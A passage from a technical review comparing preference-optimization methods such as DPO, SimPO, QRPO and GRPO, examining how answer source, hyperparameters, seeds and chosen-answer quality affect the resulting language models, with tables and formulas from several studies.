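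Training on mathematics with refreshed answers also made the policy's choice of next token much more predictable. This loss of entropy appeared at every finite refresh interval and in GRPO. Lanchantin and colleagues found no loss in the offline run, but they measured entropy on the generator's answers, and the offline generator never changes, so their measurement would miss a loss in the policy being trained. They tried adding a reward for entropy but could not find a strength that kept entropy stable.

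Likelihood displacement, by contrast, was mild in these runs. The chosen answers' log-probability did not fall substantially, and adding a term to support it brought no benefit. This fits the view that lowering the probability of current answers is safer than lowering that of old ones. But the mathematics pairs also contrast a correct solution with an incorrect one, which may protect against displacement regardless of who wrote the answers.

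### Higher scores, unmeasured spread

There is strong evidence that refreshing the answers raises scores. It did so with two losses, in two model families, and on both open-ended and checkable tasks. Lanchantin and colleagues used the same settings for every schedule, which may have favored fresh answers. With β = 0.01, the DPO loss restrains the policy very little, so a larger β or a shorter run might have helped the offline arm. Tang and colleagues made adjustments of this kind for their offline arm, but it still scored lower than the arm with fresh answers.

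Neither design measures how much freshness changes sensitivity. Tang and colleagues swept the offline arm but not the online one. Lanchantin and colleagues swept neither, and they report no repeated training runs at any interval. In the instruction-following experiments, they also picked each run's best checkpoint by its score on held-out prompts, which is sensible but hides any difference in how quickly the runs deteriorate after their peak. The win rates of 53.2 offline and 83.1 online are equally compatible with a standard deviation over seeds of one point in both arms or eight points in either.

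The indirect evidence is mixed. Tang and colleagues' online configuration worked on four tasks without retuning, and on instruction-following, intervals of 5 and 10 updates were usable but an interval of 100 was unstable. On mathematics, however, online DPO depended on how often the reference model was refreshed, a setting that ordinary offline training does not have.

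## How results vary with hyperparameters, seeds and data source

According to Premise 3, hyperparameters and random seeds decide the outcome when the answers come from a source other than the model being trained. Testing this directly requires several hyperparameter settings and several seeds for each source of answers. Most studies cover only part of this. Some vary the hyperparameters on one fixed dataset, one varies them on several kinds of data, and a few repeat their training runs.

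### Sweeps on a fixed dataset

Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, asked which loss suits an engineer who can afford only a few runs. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on public pairs of safe and unsafe answers, tested it on prompts from a different dataset, and scored its answers with a reward model. They compared DPO and SimPO with LN-DPO, a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the answer's length:

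$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LN-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\Big)\Big]$$

At their best, DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO performed almost equally well. LN-DPO's average score was 0.3% higher than DPO's, and SimPO's was 2.7% higher than DPO's. The best DPO model beat the best SimPO model 47.5% of the time. When Ahrabian and colleagues instead compared the models at the 75th percentile of each method's runs, DPO won 44.3% of the time. Many DPO runs never improved on the model they started from. Lower values of β raised DPO's scores but also increased the variation between runs with the same β, and β = 0.05 was the best compromise.

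DPO had a good peak but a poor average, probably in part because of the hyperparameter grid. The grid's learning rates ranged from 10⁻⁶, the highest that Meng and colleagues tried for preference training, to 2 × 10⁻⁵. Runs with the same β differed in learning rate and in the number of passes over the data, so the variation at low β suggests that those two choices matter more when the penalty is weak. This is consistent with the gradient of the DPO loss.

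The sweep also varied β much more widely for DPO (0.01 to 0.5, a factor of 50) than for LN-DPO (1.0 to 3.5) or SimPO (1.0 to 2.5). For a 120-token answer, LN-DPO's range is equivalent to a DPO β of about 0.008 to 0.03. LN-DPO may therefore look more stable partly because the sweep tested it over a narrower range.

A later sweep found a similar pattern for DPO. In *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral-7B-Base and tested it on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades the model's answers to a set of questions. DPO did relatively well at β = 0.01. Every other value they tried was substantially worse, and some left the model below its starting score. SimPO stayed above the starting score when they varied either β or the margin γ. Training curves and results on held-out data from the same source looked much alike across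 these settings, so an engineer watching them would not have noticed the differences in MT-Bench score.

Part of that variation may be evaluation noise. Liao and colleagues say that MT-Bench separates methods poorly, probably because it has few questions and grades each answer once. They also present the sweep as single points without repeated runs.

They also argue that γ matters more than β because β only rescales the gradient and does not move the point where training settles. This is mistaken, since β also appears inside the sigmoid. Suppose judges prefer one answer to another 75% of the time and γ is zero. The loss is then lowest when β times the gap in log-probability (per token, for SimPO) equals ln 3, or about 1.1, so the gap is 1.1 at β = 1 and 11 at β = 0.1. They may still be right, based on their sweep, that γ has a large effect in practice, but their derivation does not explain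 it.

Both studies show that offline results can depend heavily on hyperparameters. Neither repeated its sweep on answers from another source, so they don't show whether distribution shift causes this sensitivity.

### The same sweep on six kinds of data

Matrenok and colleagues did repeat the sweep. (Tang and colleagues had swept only their offline arm.) They compared DPO, SimPO and REBEL with their own loss, QRPO, which learns from single answers instead of pairs. QRPO replaces an answer's reward with its quantile, R_q, which is the share of the reference model's own answers to the same prompt that score no higher. With this reward, the sum Z that DPO had to cancel has a simple exact value, and the policy can fit its target directly:

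$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{QRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(R_q(x,y) - \beta \log Z - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big)^2\Big], \qquad Z = \beta\big(e^{1/\beta} - 1\big)$$

The starting models were a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 7 billion, neither of which had been through preference training. For each prompt, the answers came from one of three sources:

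- the original dataset (external data);
- the best and worst of six answers by the model itself, as scored by a reward model called ArmoRM;
- a random pair from those six, ranked by ArmoRM.

The experiments used each data source twice, once with the original model and once after fine-tuning it on the dataset's chosen answers, giving six data settings. In each setting, every loss was run with all combinations of three learning rates and three values of β. Each run made one pass over the data and saved five checkpoints. Across two models and two chat datasets, this gave 216 runs per loss, and a coding task added nine more.

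The answers in the two datasets come from different models. Magpie-Air's were written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is stronger than either starting model, and ArmoRM chose the pairs. UltraFeedback's were written by many models, from small open ones to GPT-4, and GPT-4 labelled them. On average, UltraFeedback's answers are worse than those of the starting models. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers from Magpie-Air therefore raised both models' scores, while fine-tuning on those from UltraFeedback lowered them.

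The table gives the score of DPO's best run in each setting. Scores are ArmoRM rewards on test prompts, multiplied by 1,000. For DPO's best models, each 10-point increase in score was associated with a gain of roughly 5 to 11 percentage points in length-controlled win rate.

| Training data | Llama, Magpie-Air | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
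| None (starting model) | 151.9 | 159.8 | 129.3 | 134.9 |
| External | 190.3 | 178.3 | 145.2 | 138.1 |
| Own answers, best and worst | 176.1 | 182.0 | 149.1 | 148.4 |
| Own answers, random pair | 180.4 | 181.0 | 148.5 | 145.8 |
| Fine-tuning on chosen answers only | 164.9 | 163.3 | 121.9 | 125.8 |
| Fine-tuning, then external | 194.3 | 190.1 | 144.3 | 141.7 |
| Fine-tuning, then own answers, best and worst | 190.4 | 189.1 | 145.2 | 148.0 |
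| Fine-tuning, then own answers, random pair | 190.7 | 188.3 | 143.6 | 145.4 |

The Llama model on Magpie-Air is a clear exception to the rule that a model's own answers are the better training data. Without prior fine-tuning, DPO scored about 10 points higher with external answers than with the model's own. REBEL and QRPO also did better with the external answers. With the Mistral model, the advantage disappeared for DPO, although the external answers were the same. The external answers came from a Llama model, so they may have been more similar to what the Llama starting model would write, but Matrenok and colleagues did not test this explanation.

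On UltraFeedback, training on the model's own answers gave better results for every loss and both models, taking the better of the two ways of forming pairs for each loss. Across all 16 combinations of loss, model and dataset without prior fine-tuning, the model's own answers gave better results in 12. This count slightly favours them, because it uses the better of two results for the model's own answers but only one result for the alternative.

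Differences in labelling could also explain the UltraFeedback result. For DPO and SimPO, GPT-4 had labelled the external pairs, while ArmoRM labelled the models' own answers and also graded the final models. Models trained on their own answers were therefore also trained on labels from the model that graded them. REBEL and QRPO used ArmoRM's scores for both data sources, and models trained with them still did better when trained on their own answers, which suggests that the labels don't fully explain the result. The poor quality of the external answers could still explain it for all four losses.

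On Magpie-Air, the choice of data setting affected scores more than the choice of loss. Each loss's tuned score varied by about 12 points or more across the six settings, and by 46 points for SimPO with the Llama model. The best scores of the four losses were within 4 points of one another. Correcting for answer length widens the gap between the losses to about 12 points for the Llama model, but the corrected scores of DPO, SimPO and QRPO still varied by more than 20 points across data settings.

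### Combinations in which every run failed

These scores all come from the best run in each data setting, so they show how good each setting can be but not how much results vary across its nine configurations. We can infer something about all nine runs only where the best checkpoint is at step 0, because then none of their saved checkpoints improved on the starting model.

SimPO failed at every setting with the Llama model and Magpie-Air's external answers. After the model was fine-tuned on the chosen answers, SimPO scored 197.6 on the same data, slightly higher than the other three losses. On its own, this looks like strong support for premise 3, because SimPO succeeded only once the model had learned to write such answers. SimPO has no reference model to limit how far the trained model drifts, so it might well be more vulnerable to unfamiliar data.

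But when QRPO trained the Mistral model on random pairs of the model's own answers to UltraFeedback prompts, no checkpoint beat the starting model either, with or without prior fine-tuning. Of the 96 combinations of loss, model, dataset and data setting, three failed completely, and two of those used self-generated data. SimPO did improve the Llama model on UltraFeedback's external answers, raising its score from 129.3 to 152.8.

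The hyperparameter grid may have put SimPO at a disadvantage. Matrenok and colleagues fixed SimPO's margin at 0.5 to give every loss the same number of runs, but Meng and colleagues had found that the best margin ranged from 0.3 to 1.6. The finding that no setting worked applies only to the nine settings tested.

The best-performing configurations are weaker evidence about sensitivity. For DPO with the Mistral model on UltraFeedback, the best learning rate was 10⁻⁷ with external answers, the lowest rate tested, and 10⁻⁶ with the best and worst of the model's own answers. Razin and colleagues also needed a lower rate for external pairs. But with the Llama model on the same dataset, the best rate was higher for external answers (10⁻⁶) than for the model's own (3 × 10⁻⁷), so external data do not consistently require a lower learning rate.

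Stopping early helped with every data source. In 21 of DPO's 24 combinations of model, dataset and data setting, the best checkpoint came before the end of the single pass. The exceptions were two runs on external answers and one on the model's own answers. Matrenok and colleagues do not report how much worse the later checkpoints performed, so these counts don't show how much stopping early helped.

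### The best source depends on β

A smaller experiment with QRPO comes closer to the interaction that premise 3 describes. Matrenok and colleagues trained the Llama model on Magpie-Air prompts at several values of β, with either external or self-generated answers. At β = 0.1, self-generated answers gave the better result once there were a few reference answers for estimating each quantile. At β = 0.003, external answers gave the experiment's best result, and self-generated answers needed many reference answers to come close.

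The two interact because of QRPO's loss. At the start of training, QRPO raises an answer's probability only if the answer's quantile exceeds β log Z, which is 0.77 at β = 0.1, 0.95 at β = 0.01 and 0.99 at β = 0.001. A model's own answers spread evenly over the quantiles, so training at first raises the probability of the top 23% of them at β = 0.1, the top 5% at β = 0.01 and about the top 1% at β = 0.001, and lowers the probability of the rest.

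External answers may not be spread evenly across quantiles. In one external dataset, the chosen answers had an average quantile of 0.91 and the rejected answers 0.45. Most chosen answers were therefore above the threshold at β = 0.1, and training raised their probability and lowered that of the rejected answers. At β = 0.01 and below, training lowered the probability of both chosen and rejected answers. The same β can therefore mildly correct the model on one dataset but lower the probability of nearly every answer in another.

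Training can still work when it lowers the probability of nearly every answer in the data. QRPO's best chat results came at β = 0.0003, presumably because the policy lowered the probability of bad answers more than that of good ones and moved the freed probability to even better answers. However, nothing in the data controls where that probability goes. Matrenok and colleagues saw models at small β improve quickly and then degrade sharply, so the stopping point matters most at the small β values where peak performance is highest.

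Their conclusion is close to premise 3. They write that research papers get their best results with weak regularisation on external data, "leveraging high variance combined with hyperparameter optimization", and that this approach would not be stable in a large training pipeline that serves many tasks. They had trained about 900 models, so their judgement is informed, but it is not a measurement, because they publish the best run from each grid and did not repeat any runs.

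### Offline DPO and online GRPO across values of β

Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026) publish a full sweep in *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*. In their narrow task, a small language model reads a request such as "make it warmer" and must reply with two numbers between −6 and 6, which set the tone of a loudspeaker. They used about 90,000 listener judgements to estimate how much people like each pair of settings, and used that estimate as the reward.

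They trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters with offline DPO and with online GRPO at four values of β. The table gives the average score on unfamiliar requests, with the percentage of replies in the correct format in brackets. A score of 1 is the point listeners like best, and a malformed reply scores 0.

| β | 0.5B, GRPO | 0.5B, DPO | 1.5B, GRPO | 1.5B, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
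| 0 | 0.44 (100) | 0.00 (0) | 0.52 (100) | 0.00 (0) |
| 0.1 | 0.49 (100) | 0.31 (47) | 0.53 (100) | 0.00 (0) |
| 0.5 | 0.52 (100) | 0.33 (81) | 0.53 (100) | 0.32 (69) |
| 1.0 | 0.50 (94) | 0.30 (98) | 0.51 (100) | 0.07 (10) |

GRPO's results hardly depended on β, whereas DPO's result with the larger model rose from 0.00 to 0.32 and then fell to 0.07 as β varied. Stylianou and colleagues attribute the failures to a lack of exploration. Offline DPO raises the probability of some replies relative to others in a fixed dataset, which doesn't include the new kinds of malformed reply that this training makes more likely. GRPO generates such replies during training, and each one receives a reward of −1.

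The row for β = 0 cannot support this explanation. With β = 0, the DPO loss is −log σ(0) whatever the policy does, so its gradient is zero and training should leave the model unchanged. Unless the software treated zero as a special case, the two scores of 0.00 are those of the models before DPO. Some of the other format failures may also predate DPO training. Without the top row, DPO's score for the smaller model barely changes with β, though its format success doubles. The larger model's score still varies widely.

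The GRPO and DPO runs differed in more than the freshness of their answers. GRPO uses a different loss, and its run had an explicit penalty for bad formatting, twice DPO's learning rate and larger batches. Stylianou and colleagues sampled DPO's answers from the starting model and added the best coordinates from their map wherever the model had missed them, so these answers were not external in the usual sense. If anything, the sweep shows that DPO can be very sensitive to β on data that are largely the model's own.

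The second half of the study supports this reading. Stylianou and colleagues sampled new pairs from the GRPO-trained models, again added the best coordinates, and trained the models further with DPO. For the larger model, they varied the number of replies GRPO sampled per prompt in the first stage. With 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 replies, GRPO alone scored between 0.50 and 0.52, and the scores after DPO were 0.27, 0.56, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.48. DPO produced both the best and the worst model, even though the starting models were almost equally good and the pairs came mostly from those models.

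### Labels and starting models as sources of variation

Two further studies show large variation from factors unrelated to the source of the answers. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered questions about diagrams and charts, and both answers in every preference pair came from that model. One version formed pairs by outcome. In the other, a judge model gave answers credit for each item on a checklist written for the question. The table gives the percentage scores.

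| Training pairs | AI2D | ChartQA | M3CoT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 82.3 | 77.0 | 81.1 |
| Own answers, sorted by outcome | 78.5 | 75.5 | 73.5 | 75.8 |
| Own answers, sorted by checklist | 86.0 | 83.0 | 79.1 | 82.7 |

Sorting by outcome lowered the model's scores on all three tests, while sorting by checklist raised them. The source of the answers was held fixed, so the gap of nearly 7 points comes from how the pairs were chosen and labelled. It is larger than the gap between offline and online DPO in Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics experiments. The same paper attributes much of DPO's trouble to distribution shift, but this result shows that self-generated data can make a model worse when the labels miss what matters.

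The starting model also affects the results, and its influence may increase when training uses freshly generated answers. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. Varying the mixture of answers in supervised fine-tuning produced eleven models. Of the answers that matched either party, the share that matched Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99 across these models. Each model then received further training on mixtures ranging from all Republican to all Democratic answers.

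A second round of supervised fine-tuning removed the effect of the starting point, and all eleven models agreed equally with both parties when the new mixture was close to balanced. DPO on a balanced mixture left each model near where it had started, and moving an extreme model back to balance required a mixture with a clear majority of opposing answers. With GRPO, some starting models could not reach balance under any mixture.

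A likely reason is that when a model nearly always picks the same option, GRPO has almost no differences in reward to learn from. DPO does not have this problem, because its pairs contain the other option whether or not the model would choose it. On this task, training on samples from the current policy could not reach some outcomes that training on a fixed dataset could. Xie and colleagues proved the same limit for online DPO when the starting model rarely gives the better answer.

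### Repeated training runs

None of the sweeps so far separates the effect of a setting from random variation between training runs. Matrenok and colleagues say that repeating the training for each setup would have cost too much. Their error margins come from sampling and scoring each model's answers three times. For models trained with DPO, these margins are below 1 point on the scale of the table above, but they don't measure how much results would differ between training runs.

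Their coding results show how much chance can distort scores. All four losses used the Llama model's own solutions to programming problems as training data, and for each loss they chose the best checkpoint from nine runs by its score on about a hundred validation problems. SimPO's chosen checkpoint passed 28.0% of test cases on those problems but only 22.3% on a separate test set of about the same size. REBEL's fell from 30.1% to 26.1% and DPO's from 31.7% to 30.2%, while QRPO's rose from 31.6% to 32.7%. Some of these differences must come from the particular problems in each set. But selecting the highest of many noisy scores also inflates the result, and a paper without a separate test set would have reported the validation scores.

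Stylianou and colleagues retrained their best configuration, which used 16 replies per prompt, with four new seeds and got scores of 0.60, 0.58, 0.56 and 0.58. The standard deviation across these seeds was 0.016, whereas scores across the five reply counts had a range of 0.33. They conclude that the method is sensitive to its hyperparameters but not unstable in itself.

This seems right for that configuration, but they picked it for its high score, so it was also the one most likely to be stable. The setting with two replies per prompt scored 0.27 in its only run. If scores at that setting vary a lot between seeds, another seed might have given 0.50, and part of the apparent effect of reply count would be due to the seed. It is hard to separate the effects of settings and seeds without repeating the low-scoring runs as well as the high-scoring ones.

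Four runs also give only a rough idea of the spread. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation lies, with 95% confidence, between these multiples of the observed one:

| Training runs | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 32 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 1.5 |

The observed 0.016 is therefore compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.009 to 0.06. Two runs give almost no information about spread, because their results will often be close by chance. Three runs, a common number in this literature, are little better.

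Testing premise 3 requires comparing two spreads, which is harder still. With three runs on each data source, one standard deviation must be more than six times the other for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. With ten runs on each, a factor of two is enough.

By that standard, Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment is weak evidence, although it ran each data source with three seeds. Results varied more across seeds with the model's own answers, the opposite of what premise 3 predicts. The ratio of the two standard deviations was 7.4 for the Llama model, which is barely significant, and 1.7 for Gemma, which is not significant. The difference in learning rates could also have caused the larger spread, which was measured in a log-probability, not in the quality of the answers.

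The choice of loss can affect results as much as the data source, since Xu and colleagues' margins varied far more across seeds under DPO than under IPO on the same pairs. A comparison of data sources that used only DPO might show a large seed effect that would not appear with another loss.

People comparing results across papers can also mistake differences between software packages for sensitivity. Matrenok and colleagues list several faults in widely used training libraries. One kept models from learning when to end an answer. Another made the reported size of the gradient grow with the number of small batches combined into one update, so a clipping threshold that was harmless on one machine could have slowed training on another. Such faults could give two laboratories different results from the same data and nominally the same settings, whatever the source of the answers.

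A proper test of premise 3 could use nine hyperparameter settings, two sources of answers and ten seeds, which makes 180 runs for one loss, one model and one dataset. That is not unusually many, since Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models for each of their losses.

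## Where other models' answers help and where they harm

In a quarter of Matrenok and colleagues' comparisons, training on other models' answers gave better results than training on the model's own. The WPO paper also found that the better source depends on the model. On general chat, the results suggest that other models' answers harm weak models less than strong ones. This is evidence against mismatch with the policy as the main cause of harm, because weak models are the least likely to write similar answers.

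### Two rounds on three models

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, compared the two sources on models of very different ability: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already put through preference training, Zephyr-7B after SFT only, and Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters. They trained each model with two rounds of DPO. The pairs in each round contained either external answers from UltraFeedback or answers generated by the model from the start of that round. A small preference model, PairRM, labelled all the pairs, so the labelling was the same for both sources. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

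| First round | Second round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| External | – | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own | – | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| External | External | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| External | Own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own | External | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own | Own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama did better with its own answers than with external ones in every comparison. Zephyr at first gained more than twice as much from external answers, but after one round of training on them, it gained four times as much from its own. Zephyr scored 33.3 when it trained on external answers first and its own second, but only 22.2 in the reverse order.

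Phi-2 scored higher with external answers each time, but the first-round gap was only 1.8 points, or about 14 of the benchmark's 805 questions, with a standard error of about 1.1 points. Two more weak models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, also scored higher with external answers, which were ahead in all nine comparisons on the three models, though never by more than 2.4 points. This consistency is mild evidence that weak models learn more from external answers.

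Sun and colleagues explain the results by distinguishing two stages of training. During "preference injection", the model has learned so little about the judge's preferences that its own samples rarely include a good answer, so training needs diverse examples. During "preference fine-tuning", the model can already write good answers, and the quality of the pairs matters more. The earlier stage resembles the case in which Xie and colleagues proved that online DPO can fail.

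To separate the effects of diversity and quality from the effect of the source, they also trained Zephyr on pairs written entirely by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These answers also came from outside Zephyr, but were better and less varied than UltraFeedback's. In the first round, Llama's answers raised Zephyr's score by 5.4 points, about as much as Zephyr's own answers did (5.6) and far less than UltraFeedback's (12.7). After a round on UltraFeedback, Llama's answers added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more UltraFeedback and 12.5 for Zephyr's own.

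The paper also proposes a test of which stage a model is in. For each prompt, PairRM compares each of two answers from the model with each of two external answers. If the model's answers win more than half of all comparisons, it should train on its own answers, and otherwise on the external ones. The published formula for the score reverses the two sources, but the algorithm and the results follow this rule. The test picked the better source in eight of nine cases across Llama, Zephyr and Phi-2. The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own answers, when its answers won 58% of comparisons but external answers helped more.

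This test depends only on whose answers the judge prefers, and doesn't measure diversity or how probable the external answers are under the model. Its success therefore suggests a simpler rule, which is to train on the better answers. That rule did not hold in Zephyr's first round, where Llama's answers were better than UltraFeedback's but helped less than half as much.

The loss function can also change the outcome. SLiC-HF uses a loss that stops separating two answers once the chosen one leads by a fixed margin. With this loss, Llama's win rate fell from 28.9 to 12.7 when a round of training on its own answers followed a round on external ones. With DPO, its win rate after the same sequence was 40.6.

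### Tasks and languages

The type of task may also matter. In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, using either the dataset's two answers or the best and worst of several samples from the starting model. One reward model labelled all the pairs. They then split the AlpacaEval 2 results by type of request, expecting the model's own answers to help most on requests with objectively right or wrong answers.

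The model's own answers were ahead by 5.7 points on mathematics and 7.0 on coding, while external answers were ahead by 2.9 on creative writing and 3.3 on personal recommendations. Over the whole benchmark the two sources nearly tied, at 27.3 and 27.9.

Each category in the breakdown has few questions. Even a category with 200 of the 805 questions would give each win rate a standard error of about 3 points, so the differences on open-ended requests could easily be due to chance. The self-generated pairs also had an advantage, because Li and Khashabi could pick the best and worst of several samples, while each external prompt came with only two answers.

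Li and Khashabi's result on mixing is more convincing. They drew half the pairs from each source and kept the total the same. Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a model without preference training, reached 20.6 with the mixture, compared with 14.2 with only external answers and 15.2 with only its own. A second dataset gave almost the same gain. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 1.5 to 4 points higher with the mixture than with the better single source. Li and Khashabi think external answers add diversity, since samples from one model often begin the same way. This fits the theory of coverage, and Kim and colleagues' sampler also mixes two sources.

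In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) came closer to isolating the source by changing only the model that wrote the answers. In the main version, EuroLLM-9B wrote 64 answers to each prompt in seven languages. A reward model scored them, and each pair consisted of the best answer and one that scored about two standard deviations below the mean. In the other version, EuroLLM-9B trained on answers from aya-3B, a smaller multilingual model. The table gives the change in average benchmark score after training on all seven languages together.

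| Language | EuroLLM-9B's own answers | aya-3B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.1 | +1.7 |
| German | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| English | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Spanish | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| French | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Italian | −1.3 | −0.1 |
| Dutch | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Average | +0.4 | +0.2 |

Zhang and colleagues call this a sharp contrast and conclude that the gap comes from the source of the answers, not their quality. Their figures support a weaker claim. The model's own answers did better in five of the seven languages, but the averages differ by only 0.2 points. Training on one language at a time widened the gap in some cases, most of all in Italian (+3.6 against −0.5).

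The experiment also does not rule out answer quality as an explanation, because the only external generator was a third of the student's size. Earlier, aya-3B had been sampled at a temperature of 0.1 and EuroLLM-9B at 0.7. A low temperature makes a model's samples nearly identical, so if the swap reused those answers, the best and worst answers in the external pairs differed less. In a side experiment on Danish, refreshing the answers during training did no better than offline DPO, though the online run had only 16 answers per prompt to choose from.

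### The quality of the chosen answer

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* concludes that the quality of the chosen answer affects results more than any other property of the data. The experiments used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, with a reward model sorting five answers to each prompt into tiers. When the rejected answer was always the worst of the five, raising the chosen answer from the second-lowest tier to the highest increased the length-controlled win rate from 25.8 to 36.5. When the chosen answer was always the best, lowering the rejected answer from the second-highest tier to the lowest increased the win rate only from 33.6 to 36.5. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

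In those comparisons, improving the chosen answer also widens the gap between it and the rejected one. In further runs that held this gap roughly constant, improving the chosen answers still added 7 to 9 points. Changing only the gap, with the same chosen answers, made a difference of about 1 point.

Mixing in 10% of data whose rejected answers came from the model itself raised the win rate from 34.5 to 39.4 when the chosen answers were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor. Increasing the share to 20% brought no further gain. But scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by about 2 points in the runs with good chosen answers.

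### Pairs from weaker models

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that a model can improve by training on answers worse than its own. This should not happen if the quality of the chosen answer limits how good the model can become, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* calls it "intuitively unreasonable" to expect results much better than the chosen answers.

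In one experiment, Tülu-3-8B-SFT was trained on pairs in which Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct always wrote the chosen answer and the 1.5B version always wrote the rejected one. No judge looked at the answers. The trained model's average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which used much larger models and about $10,000 of labelling by GPT-4o, raised it to 63.0. The 3B Qwen model averaged 57.5 and the 1.5B model 45.8. On AlpacaEval 2, training on the Qwen pairs raised the score from 12.2 to 36.1, twice that of the 3B model that wrote the chosen answers.

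Preference pairs from weaker models can improve a student even when imitating the chosen answers harms it. Geng and colleagues filtered UltraFeedback to keep only answers from models weaker than the student. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

A toy experiment shows the mechanism more clearly. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Fine-tuning on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs where the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected answer had two increased it to 81, so that almost every word became a heading. DPO with the labels reversed reduced the original count to 1.1, and DPO on pairs where both answers had three headings left it nearly unchanged at 6.1.

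A theorem in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* helps to explain why. Let π_w be the distribution of chosen answers and π_l that of rejected answers, each drawn independently for a given prompt. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The formula uses only the ratio of the chosen and rejected distributions, so both can be far from the student's own and still move it in a useful direction. Suppose a good habit, such as checking the result of a calculation, appears in 60% of the chosen answers, 20% of the rejected ones and 80% of the student's own. Imitating the chosen answers would pull the student down to 60%. At β = 1, the formula instead multiplies the student's odds of the habit by (0.6/0.4)/(0.2/0.8) = 6, which raises its rate from 80% to 96%. At β = 0.1 the factor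 is 6¹⁰, or about 60 million. The formula describes the exact optimum with unlimited data, which real runs don't reach, but the heading experiment suggests they can move a long way towards it.

Geng and colleagues prove a related result for logistic regression, where a model is a direction and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that direction and the true one. Suppose the student's cosine with the true direction is 0.8 (80% accuracy), and two teachers have cosines of 0.5 (67%) and 0.2 (56%). Subtracting the weaker teacher's unit vector from the stronger teacher's gives a vector with a component of 0.3 along the true direction. Moving the student along this vector improves it, unless the rest of the vector lines up with the student's errors. This alignment is rare in many dimensions, because independent errors are almost at right angles.

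The proof also requires training to stop early enough, because the teachers' errors build up in the student if it continues too long. So even when external pairs are useful, the result can depend on when training stops.

Across the 21 possible pairings of seven Qwen models, the student's gains grew with the quality gap between the paired answers up to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. But training the student to prefer the 72B model's answers to those of the 32B or 14B model made it worse, and the log-probabilities of both answers fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that when both answers are far better than the student's, lowering the probability of the rejected one suppresses good behaviour. This case most resembles the harm expected from distribution shift of any in their study, but the answers were both far from the student's and close to each other in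 quality.

The same study partly reconciles the two views of quality: chosen answers well below the student's level limited the gains, but improving them beyond that level made little difference. The large effect of quality in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* is also specific to AlpacaEval 2. In the runs that held the gap roughly constant, better chosen answers added 0.7 and 2.8 points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

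Later work has found both successes and failures. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B reasoning model on pairs from a 7B and a 3B model. It improved about as much as it did on pairs from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1, whose solutions a program had sorted into correct and incorrect. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that a stronger student did not improve when trained to prefer a 7B model's answers over a 3B model's, both from the ZeroSearch family of models trained to use search engines.

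One of Lee and colleagues' results fits the hypothesis poorly. They paired solutions from a single model in all four combinations of right and wrong. The student's mathematics score rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% in every case, even when the chosen solution was wrong and the rejected one was right. They infer that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. But preferring wrong solutions should usually mean preferring worse reasoning too, so some of the gain may not depend on the labels.

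Geng and colleagues' main comparison also didn't include pairs in which the student wrote both answers. It shows that pairs from weak external models can match data from much stronger models, but not whether self-generated pairs would have done better.

### Olmo 3 and the side effects of a wide gap

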